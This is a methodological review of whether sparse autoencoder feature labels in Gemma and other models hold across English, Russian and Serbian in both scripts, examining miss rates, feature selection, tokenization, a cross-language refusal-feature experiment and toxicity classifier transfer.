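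Each version comes with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence in the same language and script, within three words of its length. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases, with instructions to keep names, numbers and technical terms unchanged, then translated them into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and read naturally. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the others, usually by changing one to three words.

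The weaker Serbian paraphrases matter less than they might because the main Serbian miss rates come from the professional translations. The two kinds of text also gave similar results. At layer 53, features missed 34.6% of the professional Cyrillic translations and 33.6% of the Cyrillic paraphrases. Bad translation is therefore a much smaller concern here than in the study by Sin and colleagues.

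Karne ran all 3,600 texts through Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, using Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with 16,384 features. The labels came from Neuronpedia, which has them for layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. Each feature could have up to two labels, one from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The figures below use the Sonnet labels unless otherwise stated.

The test includes a feature-sentence pair only if the feature fires on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and has a label that describes content. Across the four layers, 6,843 pairs qualified. For each pair, Karne checked whether the feature also fired on the English paraphrase, the Russian original and the two Serbian versions. This check does not use the label, so the miss rate measures how consistently a feature fires on different versions of a sentence, whether or not the sentence fits the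 label.

### Which features survive a change of script, wording or language

Before turning to labels, Karne measured overlap at every layer of the model, choosing pairs of texts that isolate one property at a time.

| Difference between the texts | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Shared features, if each text activates 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
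| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, wording and language | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and the meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

(An earlier version of the preprint gave 0.66 for wording.) The last column converts each overlap into a number of features, using the average of about 22 active features per text at layer 31. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase would share 12 of their 22 features, compared with 5 for unrelated sentences. So roughly 7 of the 22 features are shared because the two texts mean the same thing.

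Overlap varies widely between layers, which the averages don't show. Overlap between English and the Russian paraphrase dips in the first few layers, peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle part of the network, and declines towards the output. Overlap between the two Serbian scripts stays high for most of the network, then drops sharply near the end. The labels for layer 53 cover a part of the network where features depend more on the form of the text.

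The figure for language probably overstates how much carries over between languages in general, because Russian and Serbian are both Slavic, have many related words, and were compared in the same alphabet. English and Thai would be a harder test.

The script figure seems to contradict Verma and colleagues, who found overlaps mostly below 0.3 between texts and their respelled versions. But they counted only features that favour particular languages, while Karne counted every active feature, including those for topics.

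Karne found the same order of overlaps with wider SAEs, less sparse SAEs, and two smaller Gemma models. The order was also broadly the same in Llama-3.1-8B with the Llama Scope SAEs, though the values were lower (0.48 for script).

### Miss rates by layer

The label test gave these miss rates. The Serbian average is the mean of the two scripts.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Serbian average |
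|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 21.1% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 21.5% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 24.0% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 30.1% |

When a feature at layer 53 fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, it also fired on the English paraphrase about 93% of the time, the Russian original 85%, the Serbian Latin version 74% and the Serbian Cyrillic version 65%. Someone using the features to find Serbian sentences would miss roughly a third of the Cyrillic ones whose English and Russian versions the features detect.

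Karne's headline claim is that features miss the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as within English. That ratio comes from layer 53, where the rates are 30.1% and 7.3%. At layer 16 the ratio is only 1.4. Between those layers, the Serbian rate rises by 9 points and the English rate halves. If the English rate had stayed at 14.8%, the ratio at layer 53 would have been 2, which is also the ratio of the Serbian rate to the Russian rate there. The difference in points, 22.8 at layer 53, is a better guide to what a user would notice.

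Deeper features are more selective, firing by chance on fewer unrelated sentences. Features missed 77 to 78% of those sentences at layer 16, in all four versions, and about 95% at layer 53. The deeper features also fail more often on Serbian. At layer 16, the miss rate for Serbian Cyrillic is about a tenth of the way from the rate for reworded English to the rate for unrelated text. At layer 53, it is almost a third of the way.

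One feature can contribute many pairs, and those pairs tend to behave alike, so in the latest version of the preprint Karne calculates the uncertainty by resampling whole features instead of single pairs. This widened the interval for Serbian Cyrillic at layer 16 from 18.8–23.7% to 15.8–28.8%. At layer 53, Serbian Cyrillic still differs clearly from the English paraphrases, with intervals of 30.7–38.6% and 5.8–9.0% respectively.

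The labelling model made little difference. With Gemini's labels, for which a different set of features qualified, the rates at layer 53 were 7.9% for English paraphrases, 22.3% for Serbian Latin and 30.3% for Serbian Cyrillic. Model size mattered more. With Gemini's labels, the Serbian average at the deepest labelled layer was 26% in the 27-billion-parameter model, 33% in the 12-billion-parameter model and 54% in the 1-billion-parameter model, whose English rate was 5.9%. The three layers are at similar relative depths, so the comparison is reasonably fair, though the interval for the smallest model is wide (43–67%).

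The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is the most tightly controlled in the study, because only the alphabet changes. At layer 16, the miss rate for Cyrillic was 1.02 times the rate for Latin, and the interval (0.91 to 1.12) is consistent with no difference. The ratio was 1.11 at layer 31, 1.17 at layer 40 and 1.35 at layer 53 (1.23 to 1.49). With Gemini's labels, it was 1.36 at layer 53, and in the 12-billion-parameter model it was 1.33 at the deepest labelled layer.

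Names could have contributed to this gap, since a name like "London" is spelled the same in English and Serbian Latin but not in Cyrillic. Karne therefore split the sentences by subject. Cyrillic did worse in every group, by 14 to 23%, including science and travel, which the preprint describes as light on names. That description is doubtful for travel, because travel guides are full of place names. The absence of a gap at layer 16 is better evidence against names as the cause, since shared spellings should help most in the early layers.

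### Two features that went silent

Both labelling models labelled feature 8424 in layer 40 "diseases and conditions". One test sentence begins by mentioning infectious diseases and dangerous animals. The feature fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic versions of this sentence but not on the Serbian Latin version, which is a clear miss. It also runs against the overall pattern, because features miss less often in Serbian Latin than in Serbian Cyrillic.

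Sonnet labeled feature 4327 in the same layer "Olympic athletes", and Gemini labeled it "Olympic athletes and comebacks". The feature fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, Maciej Krezel, in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Whether this counts against the label is debatable, because a visually impaired skier would normally compete in the Paralympics, and a strict reader of "Olympic athletes" might not expect the feature to fire in any language.

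Karne gives no activation values for these examples, so it is unclear whether either feature only just fell below its threshold.

### What counts as a miss

The skier is a mild case of a problem that Karne found by checking 60 misses by hand. The sample had 15 misses per layer and one per feature, split almost evenly between the two Serbian scripts. Karne judged that the label fully described the feature's top-activating examples on Neuronpedia in 50 cases and at least partly described them in 55 (92%). But Karne found the labelled concept clearly present in the sentence that the feature had missed in 25 cases (42%), and at least partly present in 35 (58%).

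In the other 25 cases, the label was already wrong in English, and the feature did not fire in Serbian, as expected from the label. Some of the published examples look like this. Feature 11478 in layer 31 is labelled "emergency preparedness", but the Serbian Cyrillic sentence it missed is about negotiators and the unclear demands of prisoners. The feature may respond to crises more broadly than its label suggests. Other examples clearly contain the labelled concept. Feature 4430 in layer 40, labelled "mice", missed a Serbian Cyrillic sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic.

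The true miss rate is the share of misses among all sentences that contain the concept. Multiplying the observed miss rate by 58% does not give this rate, because nobody checked how often the concept was present in sentences on which the feature fired. For example, among 1,000 pairs at layer 53, about 301 are Serbian misses. If 58% of those contain the concept, about 176 are genuine misses. The other 699 pairs are successes, and an unknown share of them contain the concept.

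| Share of successes that contain the concept | Genuine misses as a share of all sentences with the concept |
|---|---|
| 40% | 39% |
| 58% | 30% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 100% | 20% |

The concept is probably present more often when a feature fires in all the languages, which would put the rate below 30%. In the most favourable case it is still 20%, or 15% under the stricter count, which requires the concept to be clearly present. The same check on misses of English paraphrases might lower the English rate too, so the difference between the languages could grow or shrink.

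Karne treats both kinds of miss as evidence that a label that fits the top-activating examples does not reliably describe the feature elsewhere. That conclusion still holds after the hand check, and it may be the more important one for someone deciding whether to trust a label in English. It gives weaker support to the claim that labels fail in Serbian in particular.

The 58% has a 95% interval of 46% to 70%, and the study's author was the only annotator. Karne has released the sentences, the code and the stored labels, so others could repeat the judgements on a larger sample that includes successes as well as failures, without telling the annotators which script failed.

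### How the selection of features affects the comparison

The feature selection used English and Russian but not Serbian, so some difference between Serbian and the other two would appear even if the model and the SAE treated all three languages alike.

A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that each feature works in any given language with a probability of 80%, independently of the other languages, and that where it works it fires on 90% of the sentences it should. Now keep only features that fire in both English and Russian. All of them work in those two languages, so they miss 10% of further English and Russian sentences. In Serbian, 80% of them work, and the miss rate is

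$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$$

This pattern of 10%, 10% and 28% is close to the figures at layer 53, but the example assumes nothing special about Serbian. Russian would have had the 28% if the selection had used English and Serbian. The selection could also explain why the gap widens in deeper layers. Raising the probability from 80% to 95% would lower the third language's miss rate to 14.5%, so if features become more specific to individual languages in deeper layers, the gap would grow for any language left out of the selection.

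Someone who trusts a label because the feature works in English and Russian would still miss 28% of the Serbian sentences. But the example makes the ranking of English, then Russian, then Serbian weaker evidence that features handle Serbian worse than Russian. Karne's dataset already allows a fairer comparison, which would choose features that fire on the English original and a Serbian paraphrase, then test them on Russian. This would show how much of the gap is specific to Serbian.

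The English paraphrase has a further advantage because it resembles both texts used for selection. It shares its language with the English original and its phrasing with the Russian paraphrase, which is a translation of it. The Serbian translation resembles only the English original, and only in phrasing.

Most of this does not apply to the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. The selection used Russian text, which is in Cyrillic, and no Serbian text. If anything, that should favour features that work on Cyrillic letters, but the features missed Serbian Cyrillic more often than Serbian Latin.

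### One token per sentence and one kind of dictionary

Karne read the features only on the last token of each sentence, which in most sentences is presumably the full stop. This helps the comparison between scripts because a full stop is the same character in both, so any difference in the features there must come from what the model carried forward from the earlier words.

Measuring features only on the last token makes the labels hard to judge. A feature that fires mid-sentence can count as a miss. A feature active on the last token may also be responding to the overall meaning of the sentence, which could explain why so many sentences in the hand check lacked the labelled concept.

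At layer 16, only 1,072 of the 4,777 pairs that fired in English and Russian had a content label. These content pairs failed to fire in Serbian Latin 20.8% of the time, compared with 14.4% for all pairs, so the rate for the excluded pairs was about 13%. Most of the labels that Karne excluded describe surface form. A feature for the end of a sentence would fire on a final full stop in any language, so the lower failure rate of such features is unsurprising.

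A researcher could also use Karne's released data to check how often another feature fired in place of the one that missed, as happens in absorption. For each miss, they could list the features active on the Serbian version but not the English one, and count how many have labels similar to the inactive feature's.

Karne ran the label test only on three sizes of Gemma 3, always with Neuronpedia's labels. The Llama model and the wider SAEs appear only in the overlap comparison, which doesn't use labels. An SAE with 262,144 features would probably divide topics more finely, and the miss rate of any one feature could be quite different.

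### Scarcity in web text

Karne argues that the failures occur because features work best on the kinds of text that were common in training. The main evidence is the share of each language in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, which is about 45% English, 5 to 6% Russian and around 0.2% Serbian. Miss rates, averaged over the four layers, rise as these shares fall, from 10.1% for English to 15.3% for Russian, 22.2% for Serbian Latin and 26.1% for Serbian Cyrillic.

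Selecting the features would produce much of that order by itself, so the main evidence for the scarcity explanation is the difference between Serbian's two scripts. The explanation holds only if Serbian Cyrillic is rarer than Serbian Latin in the training text, which nobody outside Google can check directly. The proportions in Common Crawl may be a poor guide, because Google DeepMind corrected Gemma 3's training text for imbalances between languages.

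Karne states that Serbian text online is more often in Latin than in Cyrillic, citing the Serbian domain registry, RNIDS. The source, *Cyrbusters panel debate held* (2016), is a ten-year-old report on a panel debate about myths concerning Cyrillic on the internet. A debate is weak, indirect evidence of how much text exists in each script.

Domain registrations show a similar pattern. According to the Internet Society NGO, Serbia had 157,783 registered names under the Latin-script ending .rs at the end of last year and 3,189 under the Cyrillic ending .срб, which is about 2% of the total. These figures don't measure how much text is in each script, because a site with an .rs address can publish entirely in Cyrillic.

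CLARIN.SI's *CLASSLA-web*, a set of web corpora for South Slavic languages, marks each Serbian document as Latin or Cyrillic. Counting the words in each group would replace the estimate with a measurement of at least one large sample of the Serbian web. Common Crawl's annotations would not be enough, because they record the language that a detection program assigns to a page, and the language code for Serbian covers both scripts.

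In an earlier study, Karne wrote that people use both scripts about equally often in everyday life, and inferred that any large training corpus would contain the same concepts in both. That inference can't be true if Karne's later scarcity explanation is. The claim about everyday use and the scarcity explanation can both be partly right, because everyday use includes road signs, schoolbooks and handwriting, which may differ from web pages.

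Croatian and Bosnian also complicate the count. Their speakers and Serbian speakers understand one another easily, and their text is overwhelmingly in Latin script, so a model trained on a lot of Croatian has in effect been trained on Serbian Latin too. Serbian Cyrillic gets no such help except from the letters it shares with Russian and other Cyrillic languages. This supports the idea that Serbian Cyrillic is less familiar to the model. It also means that even a precise measure of Serbian's share of the training text would understate the model's exposure to the Latin version.

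Scarcity doesn't explain why the gap between the scripts is absent at layer 16 and large at layer 53. Karne suggests that representations in deeper layers depend more on the form of the input, but acknowledges that the data can't establish this. Another possibility is that the late layers are preparing the next word, which has to be in the right script. Lindsey and colleagues found that features in the last layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku are highly specific to one language. Preparing the next word would make features depend on the script, but scarcity or something like it would still be needed to explain why Cyrillic does worse than Latin.

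### Extra tokens in Cyrillic

The same Serbian sentences take 39.5 tokens on average in Latin script and 45.0 in Cyrillic, because Gemma's tokenizer splits Cyrillic words into more pieces. The model might represent a word less clearly when it is split into more pieces, and the features would then activate more weakly. This could produce misses even if the two scripts were equally common in training. But a rare script is also likely to be tokenized worse, so the effects of rarity and tokenization are hard to separate.

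Karne tested the idea by counting how many more tokens the Cyrillic version of each of the 300 sentences has than the Latin one. The difference ranged from −3 to 19, with a mean of 5.4. Its correlation with the overlap between the two versions, averaged over all layers, was −0.17, so it accounts for about 3% of the variation in overlap. The difference was almost uncorrelated with the number of active features (0.03). Karne concludes that tokenization doesn't meaningfully affect the results. In the earlier study, which used sentences of 7 to 13 words, the two scripts differed by only one or two tokens and the correlation was also close to zero.

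This check is weaker than it looks, for three reasons. It uses overlap, while the claim about labels concerns misses. It averages over all layers, while the gap in misses appears only from layer 31 onward. And a correlation across sentences can only detect an effect that varies between sentences. Almost every sentence has more tokens in Cyrillic, and if breaking words into more pieces weakened the features by about the same amount in each sentence, the correlation would be zero despite the effect.

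Sentence length could also conceal part of a harmful effect of extra tokens. Longer sentences have larger differences in token count because they contain more words. Jermyn and Gurnee found that overlap between translations rises with the length of the text. If that also holds for two scripts of one language, longer sentences would have both a larger difference and a higher overlap, which would push the correlation upwards. Measuring extra tokens per word instead of per sentence would remove this problem.

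A more direct test would compare the two miss rates on sentences with similar token counts in both scripts. In about a quarter of Karne's sentences, the Cyrillic version has at most three more tokens than the Latin one. If features at layer 53 still missed Cyrillic about 1.35 times as often as Latin on those sentences, the extra tokens could hardly be the cause. If the ratio fell towards 1, much of the gap would come from the tokenizer. A language whose words it splits into many tokens could then have high miss rates even if the model had seen a lot of its text.

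## Cases where a feature means something different in another language

Karne's test counts a miss when a feature fires on one version of a sentence and stays at zero on another, so it can only find features that stop firing. A feature could also keep firing in the second language but respond to something else there. That failure is worse for anyone relying on English labels, because a search using the feature would return the wrong texts instead of just missing some.

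### Telling silence from a change of meaning

Translated sentences work well for detecting when a feature fails to fire in another language, but poorly for detecting when its meaning has changed. To learn what else a feature responds to in Russian, a researcher has to run it on Russian text that lacks the labelled content and read the texts on which it fires.

The measures introduced earlier combine into a single number for this purpose. If $T^{+}$ and $T^{-}$ are in the same language, the contrast is the difference between the two activation rates:

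$$D_i = \mathrm{AR}_i(T^{+}) - \mathrm{AR}_i(T^{-}) = 1 - \mathrm{MR}_i - \mathrm{FF}_i$$

Four invented cases for a feature labelled "diseases" show how it behaves:

| Case | Fires on disease texts | Fires on other texts | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, label holds | 80% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Second language, silent | 4% | 2% | 0.02 |
| Second language, fires on almost anything | 85% | 80% | 0.05 |
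| Second language, responds to something else | 5% | 30% | −0.25 |

The contrast is near zero both for a silent feature and for one that fires on almost anything, so studies have to report the two rates along with it. Even a negative contrast doesn't prove that the meaning changed between languages, because the feature may respond to the same unexpected thing in English, where the labeller overlooked it. Karne's hand check found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences, which suggests that this is common. Showing a change of meaning requires firings that fit the label in English and something else in the second language.

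### A refusal feature that reversed in Japanese

The most direct claim that a feature's meaning changes between languages comes from an informal experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. The experimenter had GPT-4o mini translate 200 harmful requests into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. Gemma answered in each language, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was a refusal. For each feature in a 16,384-feature SAE, the experimenter then tested whether higher activation went with more refusals.

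In a logistic model, a rise of one standard deviation in feature 14018's activation multiplied the odds of refusal by about 2.7 in English (coefficient +0.979, p = 0.014) and by about 0.46 in Japanese (coefficient −0.787). Many other features that predicted refusal in English also lost their predictive power in the other languages, and some reversed direction.

A p-value of 0.014 means that a feature unrelated to refusal would look this good 1.4% of the time. With 16,384 features, that makes

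$$16{,}384 \times 0.014 \approx 229$$

features that would reach this level by chance alone. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, which the experimenter used, the number would be about 819. The experimenter found only dozens of significant features in English. Features that never fired on these prompts dropped out of the test, so the true number of candidates was smaller, but if 1,000 to 2,000 remained, chance would still produce 50 to 100. All the English associations could be noise.

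If these features predicted refusal in English only by chance, the pattern in the other languages would need no further explanation. Their coefficients in Japanese, for example, would be near zero and negative about half the time.

The Japanese result for feature 14018 is harder to attribute to chance than the English one. The test looked only for a positive association, so the p-value of 0.999 corresponds to about 0.001 for a negative one. How surprising that is depends on how many features the experimenter could have singled out. With three languages, at least one reversal this strong would occur by chance about 14% of the time if there were 50 candidate features, and about half the time if there were 230. Choosing features on one half of the English prompts and testing them on the other half would have shown how many of the English associations were real.

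The association in English was also weak. If the test used one answer to each of the 200 requests, a p-value of 0.014 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16, so activation accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in refusals. A coefficient near 1 is consistent with such a weak correlation only if the feature fired on very few prompts or the model refused nearly all or almost none of the requests, and in either case a few answers could determine the coefficient's sign.

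Several features of the design could have put a handful of answers in the wrong group:

- The experimenter cut each answer off after 30 tokens. Japanese puts the verb and its negation at the end of the sentence, so an answer that opens politely might not have reached its refusal by then.
- GPT-4o mini makes mistakes as a judge. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, compared its refusal judgements with human ones on 600 examples and found 92.5% agreement. At that rate it would misjudge about 15 of 200 answers.
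- Nobody checked the translations.

The write-up also gives two conflicting locations for feature 14018, the model's final layer and layer 12. Each SAE numbers its features separately, so these would be two unrelated features, and a reader can't look up the right one to see what activates it.

Even with a larger sample and better judgements, a feature could predict refusal without meaning refusal. Suppose a feature responds to requests about fraud in every language. In English the model refuses 90% of those requests and 70% of the others, so the feature predicts refusal. In Japanese it refuses 40% of the fraud requests and 60% of the others, so the same feature predicts compliance. The feature still means "fraud" in both languages, and only the model's behaviour differs. The experimenter chose feature 14018 for its correlation with refusal, not its label, so the result doesn't bear on whether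 any English label holds in Japanese.

A feature that seems to mean something different in another language may only be responding more weakly there, and results from Aziz and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They computed a direction for harmfulness from ten languages with plenty of training text. It separated harmful from harmless prompts in 23 languages, mostly with an AUC above 0.85 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This held even though refusals of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in the ten languages to 43.9% in the six with the least text. The average score of harmful prompts also fell in those six languages, much as a feature's raw score might fall towards its threshold, so the response weakened but did not reverse. However, a direction computed from averages is not an SAE feature and may be more stable.

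### Features that fire in every language on a full stop

A feature can fire reliably in many languages and still have little to do with the content. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, had five open models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solve school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept the problems it solved in all six languages (60 to 202 of 250) and trained SAEs on its activity during the solutions.

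To see what the shared features respond to, they examined four layers, each from a different model. They looked at the last token before the final answer, took the features active there in at least four of the six languages, and ranked them by how many problems activated them and how strongly. They then read the snippets for nine of the top features, none of which concerns the mathematics. Six fire on punctuation where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, such as the full stop after "Seth is 16" or the French "16 ans". One fires on the word that introduces the answer, such as the German "ist" or the Spanish "es". The other two mark the start of a reasoning step or a change of format.

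These features keep their meaning across languages, but they show how a wrong label can appear to hold. A labeller who saw only English snippets ending in "should be 29." and "final answer is 30." might write "monetary totals". The feature would fire on almost all translations of those snippets, so the label would pass. The label would fail only on sentences that end in a full stop and don't mention money. Karne's last-token test could include features of this kind if their labels describe content.

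The audit can't show how common such features are. Bogdanov and Huang examined only the position where punctuation was most likely, and they trained their SAEs on very little text. For Gemma-3-4B, they used about 122,000 tokens per layer, all from mathematics solutions, whereas a Gemma Scope SAE is trained on billions of tokens of general text. Shared features in a public dictionary are probably more varied, like the one for ordinals in Tiny Aya.

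The study also measured how many of the 128 features active at a given position were the same in two languages' solutions to one problem. The share was 87 to 96% in Gemma-3-4B and 4 to 6% in Llama-3.2-3B, and in the two Qwen models it rose with depth from about 12% to more than 50%. Gemma's high share isn't strong evidence that the features mean the same thing in both languages. Bogdanov and Huang note that Gemma's overlap is about 90% whether or not the two solutions are to the same problem, so most of the shared features can't be specific to the problem.

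Next, they tested whether shared features do the same job in each language. They took a solution in one language, found the features that were also active in another language's solution to the same problem, and replaced their activations with the values from the second solution. If the features were interchangeable, the model's next prediction should barely change. In Gemma, where the two solutions shared about 89% of their active features, the swap changed the model's most likely next token in about a third of cases.

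Some of that disruption probably has nothing to do with language, because the two solutions also differ in wording, and positions the same distance from the end can fall at different points in the argument. The study's same-language control copies a solution's values back into itself, which can't change anything. Swapping values between two different English solutions to the same problem would have shown how much disruption wording alone causes.

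A second control used values from a different problem. In five of the seven layers tested with ordinary SAEs, these disrupted the prediction more than values from the same problem did, so in most of the models the shared features carry some information about the problem. Gemma was one of the two exceptions. Bogdanov and Huang also trained SAEs with a penalty that pushes them to use similar features for the same problem in any language. This raised the similarity between languages at nearly every layer, but made the shared features more interchangeable at only 39 of 78 layers. Training features to fire on the same texts therefore doesn't reliably give them the same effect.

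### Features that follow the word instead of the meaning

A feature could change meaning between languages if it responds to a spelling. For example, the Dutch word "brand" means "fire". A feature labelled "brands and trademarks" that responds to the string "brand" would miss Dutch sentences about trademarks, which use the word "merk", and would activate on Dutch reports of house fires.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, looked for this within English. They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct senses, such as "bank", from a corpus in which people had marked the sense of each word. They then compared the activity of the model's own neurons on four kinds of sentence pairs: same word and same sense, same word with a different sense, different words with the same sense, and unrelated words. Where $M$ is the average similarity for each kind of pair, they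 define the contribution of the word form as

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different sense}} - M_{\text{different word, same sense}}}{M_{\text{same word, same sense}} - M_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

A positive value means that sharing a word makes two activity patterns more alike than sharing a meaning does. The value was positive in every layer of all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word form's influence weakens but does not disappear as the model computes the meaning.

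The Dutch word "brand" means "fire", so it shares its spelling with one English word and its meaning with another. If shared spelling also affected a model's response more than shared meaning between languages, its response to the Dutch "brand" would be closer to its response to the English "brand" than to "fire". That is an extrapolation, because every sentence in the study is English. Context may work against it, since Deng and colleagues found that the language of the surrounding sentence changes which features fire on a word.

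The SAE results use a looser definition. Ait Hou and Hwa call a feature sense-blind if it fires on both senses of a word and its average activations on them differ by less than half a standard deviation. Of the features active on an ambiguous word, 18 to 36% were sense-blind, depending on the layer and the model (GPT-2 or a small Pythia model). A GPT-2 dictionary four times the size gave nearly the same shares, so adding features did not separate the senses.

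The classification of individual features is noisy because, with about ten sentences per sense, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations. A feature with a true difference of 0.8, conventionally considered large, would be classified as sense-blind about a quarter of the time. Some features classified as sense-blind may therefore distinguish the senses reasonably well, and some that passed may not.

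Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is feature 5132 in layer 8 of a GPT-2 SAE, which Neuronpedia automatically labels "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". The feature is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell", and it fires on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form. That seems unlikely to me, since these words have no form in common, and a feature that fires this often would look blind to most distinctions anyone tested.

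It is much better evidence about labels. The feature fires on 47.5% of inputs, and intensifying words for sound or scale can't make up close to that share, so nearly all of its firings don't match its label. It would probably fire on about half of all inputs in a second language too. A researcher who tested it only on translated sentences about loud noises would conclude that the label holds in Dutch, and one who read its Dutch firings would conclude that its meaning had changed. Both would be mistaken, because the label was already wrong in English.

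There seems to be no published test of SAE features on words that are spelled alike in two languages but have different meanings, which linguists call false friends or interlingual homographs. The nearest work looks at models' answers and at word vectors. In *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025), researchers asked models whether an English word and a foreign word have the same meaning. LLaMA-2 was right on 83% of cognates, which look alike and share a meaning, but on only 55% of interlingual homographs, where guessing would give about 50%. The models seem to treat words with the same spelling as having the same meaning, at least when asked about words in isolation.

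*Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) compares Dutch–English models with different vocabularies. The Dutch and English vectors for a false friend were less alike when each language had its own vocabulary entry for the word than when they shared one. Large commercial models normally have one vocabulary for all languages, so "brand" enters the network as the same vector in Dutch and English, and only the later layers can separate the two meanings.

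A test on SAE features would need few sentences:

| Text | Feature for trademarks | Feature for the string "brand" |
|---|---|---|
| English, about a shoe brand ("brand") | Fires | Fires |
| Dutch, about a shoe brand ("merk") | Fires | Silent |
| Dutch, about a house fire ("brand") | Silent | Fires |

The last row distinguishes a feature whose meaning changes from one that does not fire. Translating the feature's English examples never produces this case, because a translator turns "brand" into "merk", and a test on the translated text would record only that the feature did not fire. Running the last row at several layers would also show whether features depend less on spelling in later layers, as GPT-2's neurons partly do.

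### Toxicity classifiers carried over from English

If features often changed meaning between languages, a classifier trained on their activations in English should fail badly in other languages. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* tests this on toxicity detection. The researchers ran posts through Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs, summed each feature's activations over the tokens of a post, and counted the feature as on if the total exceeded 1. They trained a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, on English posts and applied it unchanged to German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese posts. For comparison, they trained a "native" classifier for each language on posts in that language.

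| Language | F1, trained on English | F1, trained on the same language | Fall | Overlap of the top 20 features | Roughly shared, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 9% | 0.237 | 8 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 17% | 0.212 | 7 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 25% | 0.098 | 4 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 31% | 0.061 | 2 |

The last column converts each overlap into a number of features. The instruction-tuned version of the model gave almost the same scores, between 0.599 for Chinese and 0.903 for Russian.

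The contrast $D_i$ shows what these scores imply about individual features. If $w_i$ is the weight that feature $i$ received in English, the gap between the classifier's average score for toxic posts and its average score for other posts in language $L$ is

$$\sum_i w_i D_i^{L}$$

where $D_i^L$ is the share of toxic posts on which the feature is on, minus the share of other posts. A silent feature adds nothing to the sum. One whose association with toxicity has reversed subtracts from it. If most of the important features had reversed, the English classifier would do worse than guessing. Its 0.888 on Russian means that enough of the weight fell on features that kept their association with toxicity, although a few reversals could hide among thousands of features.

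The Chinese score is close to what guessing would produce on a balanced set of posts, which is about 0.5 if the score averages over both classes. The sum must be small, but this could be because many features didn't activate or because some kept their association while others reversed it. The published scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

Language may not be the main cause. In a third condition, the researchers translated the posts into English, and the scores were almost identical to those for direct transfer, at 0.886 for Russian, 0.771 for Spanish, 0.708 for German and 0.593 for Chinese. The paper describes this condition in more than one way. If an English-trained classifier read the English translations, it did no better on Chinese posts once they were in English, so features that fail on Chinese text can't be the whole explanation. The collections could differ in what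 their annotators called toxic or in the subjects people were being rude about. Translation could also have removed the insults.

Averaged over the multilingual test, a classifier trained on the model's raw vectors scored 0.792 at layer 20, and one trained on the SAE features scored 0.794. Whatever limits performance across languages seems to affect both.

The small overlaps between the top features seem to be evidence that toxicity activates different features in each language. A native Chinese classifier reaches 0.856 on SAE features, so the dictionary contains features informative about toxic Chinese. Only about two of the classifier's top 20 features are also in the English list, so someone using that list to find toxic Chinese posts might miss most of them.

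But top-20 lists are unstable even within one language. Many of the thousands of features are correlated, so a classifier can spread its weight in different ways and score equally well. The researchers chose the top 20 features from the same native-language posts in two ways, by classifier weight and by difference in average activation, and the overlap between the two lists disappeared as they added training data. Without knowing how much the lists from two separate samples of English posts overlap, we can't tell how much of the difference between the English and Chinese lists is due to language.

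A researcher could answer the question more directly with the existing data by computing the contrast on Chinese posts for each of the top 20 English features, then counting how many fell to about zero and how many turned negative. Reading the Chinese and English posts that activate the negative features would then show whether any had changed meaning.

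## What happens when the same feature is changed in several languages

Activation rates, overlaps and classifier scores all depend on when a feature fires, but they don't measure its effect on the model's next words. A feature could fire on a Russian sentence exactly as it does on the English original and still barely affect the output, because later layers may use the same vector differently in Russian.

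Multiplying a feature's activation $a_i$ by $\alpha$ changes the model's vector by $(\alpha - 1)\,a_i\mathbf{d}_i$, where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction. Let $m$ be a number that describes the output, such as the probability of the right next word, and let $\mathbf{g}$ be its gradient, which gives the change in $m$ for a small change in each entry of the vector. Then, approximately,

$$\Delta m \approx (\alpha - 1)\; a_i\; (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g})$$

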